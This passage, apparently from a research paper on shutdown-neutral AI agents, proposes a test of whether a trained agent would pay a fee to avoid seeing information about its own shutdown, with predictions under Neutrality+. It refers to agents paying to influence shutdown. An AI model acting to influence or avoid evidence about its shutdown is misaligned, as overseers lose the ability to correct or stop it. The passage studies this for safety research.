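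The reported tests measure how agents choose between lengths, how well they pursue their goals and whether they pay to influence shutdown, but not whether they would avoid information. Researchers could test for avoidance by offering a trained model the investment above and letting it either see the reading for free or pay a small fee not to see it. If the reading is high in 90% of short runs and 10% of long ones, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and predicts its own choices will pay the fee, but it won't if the figures are 70% and 30%. An agent that had learned to treat the reading as evidence about its own shutdown wouldn't pay in either case.
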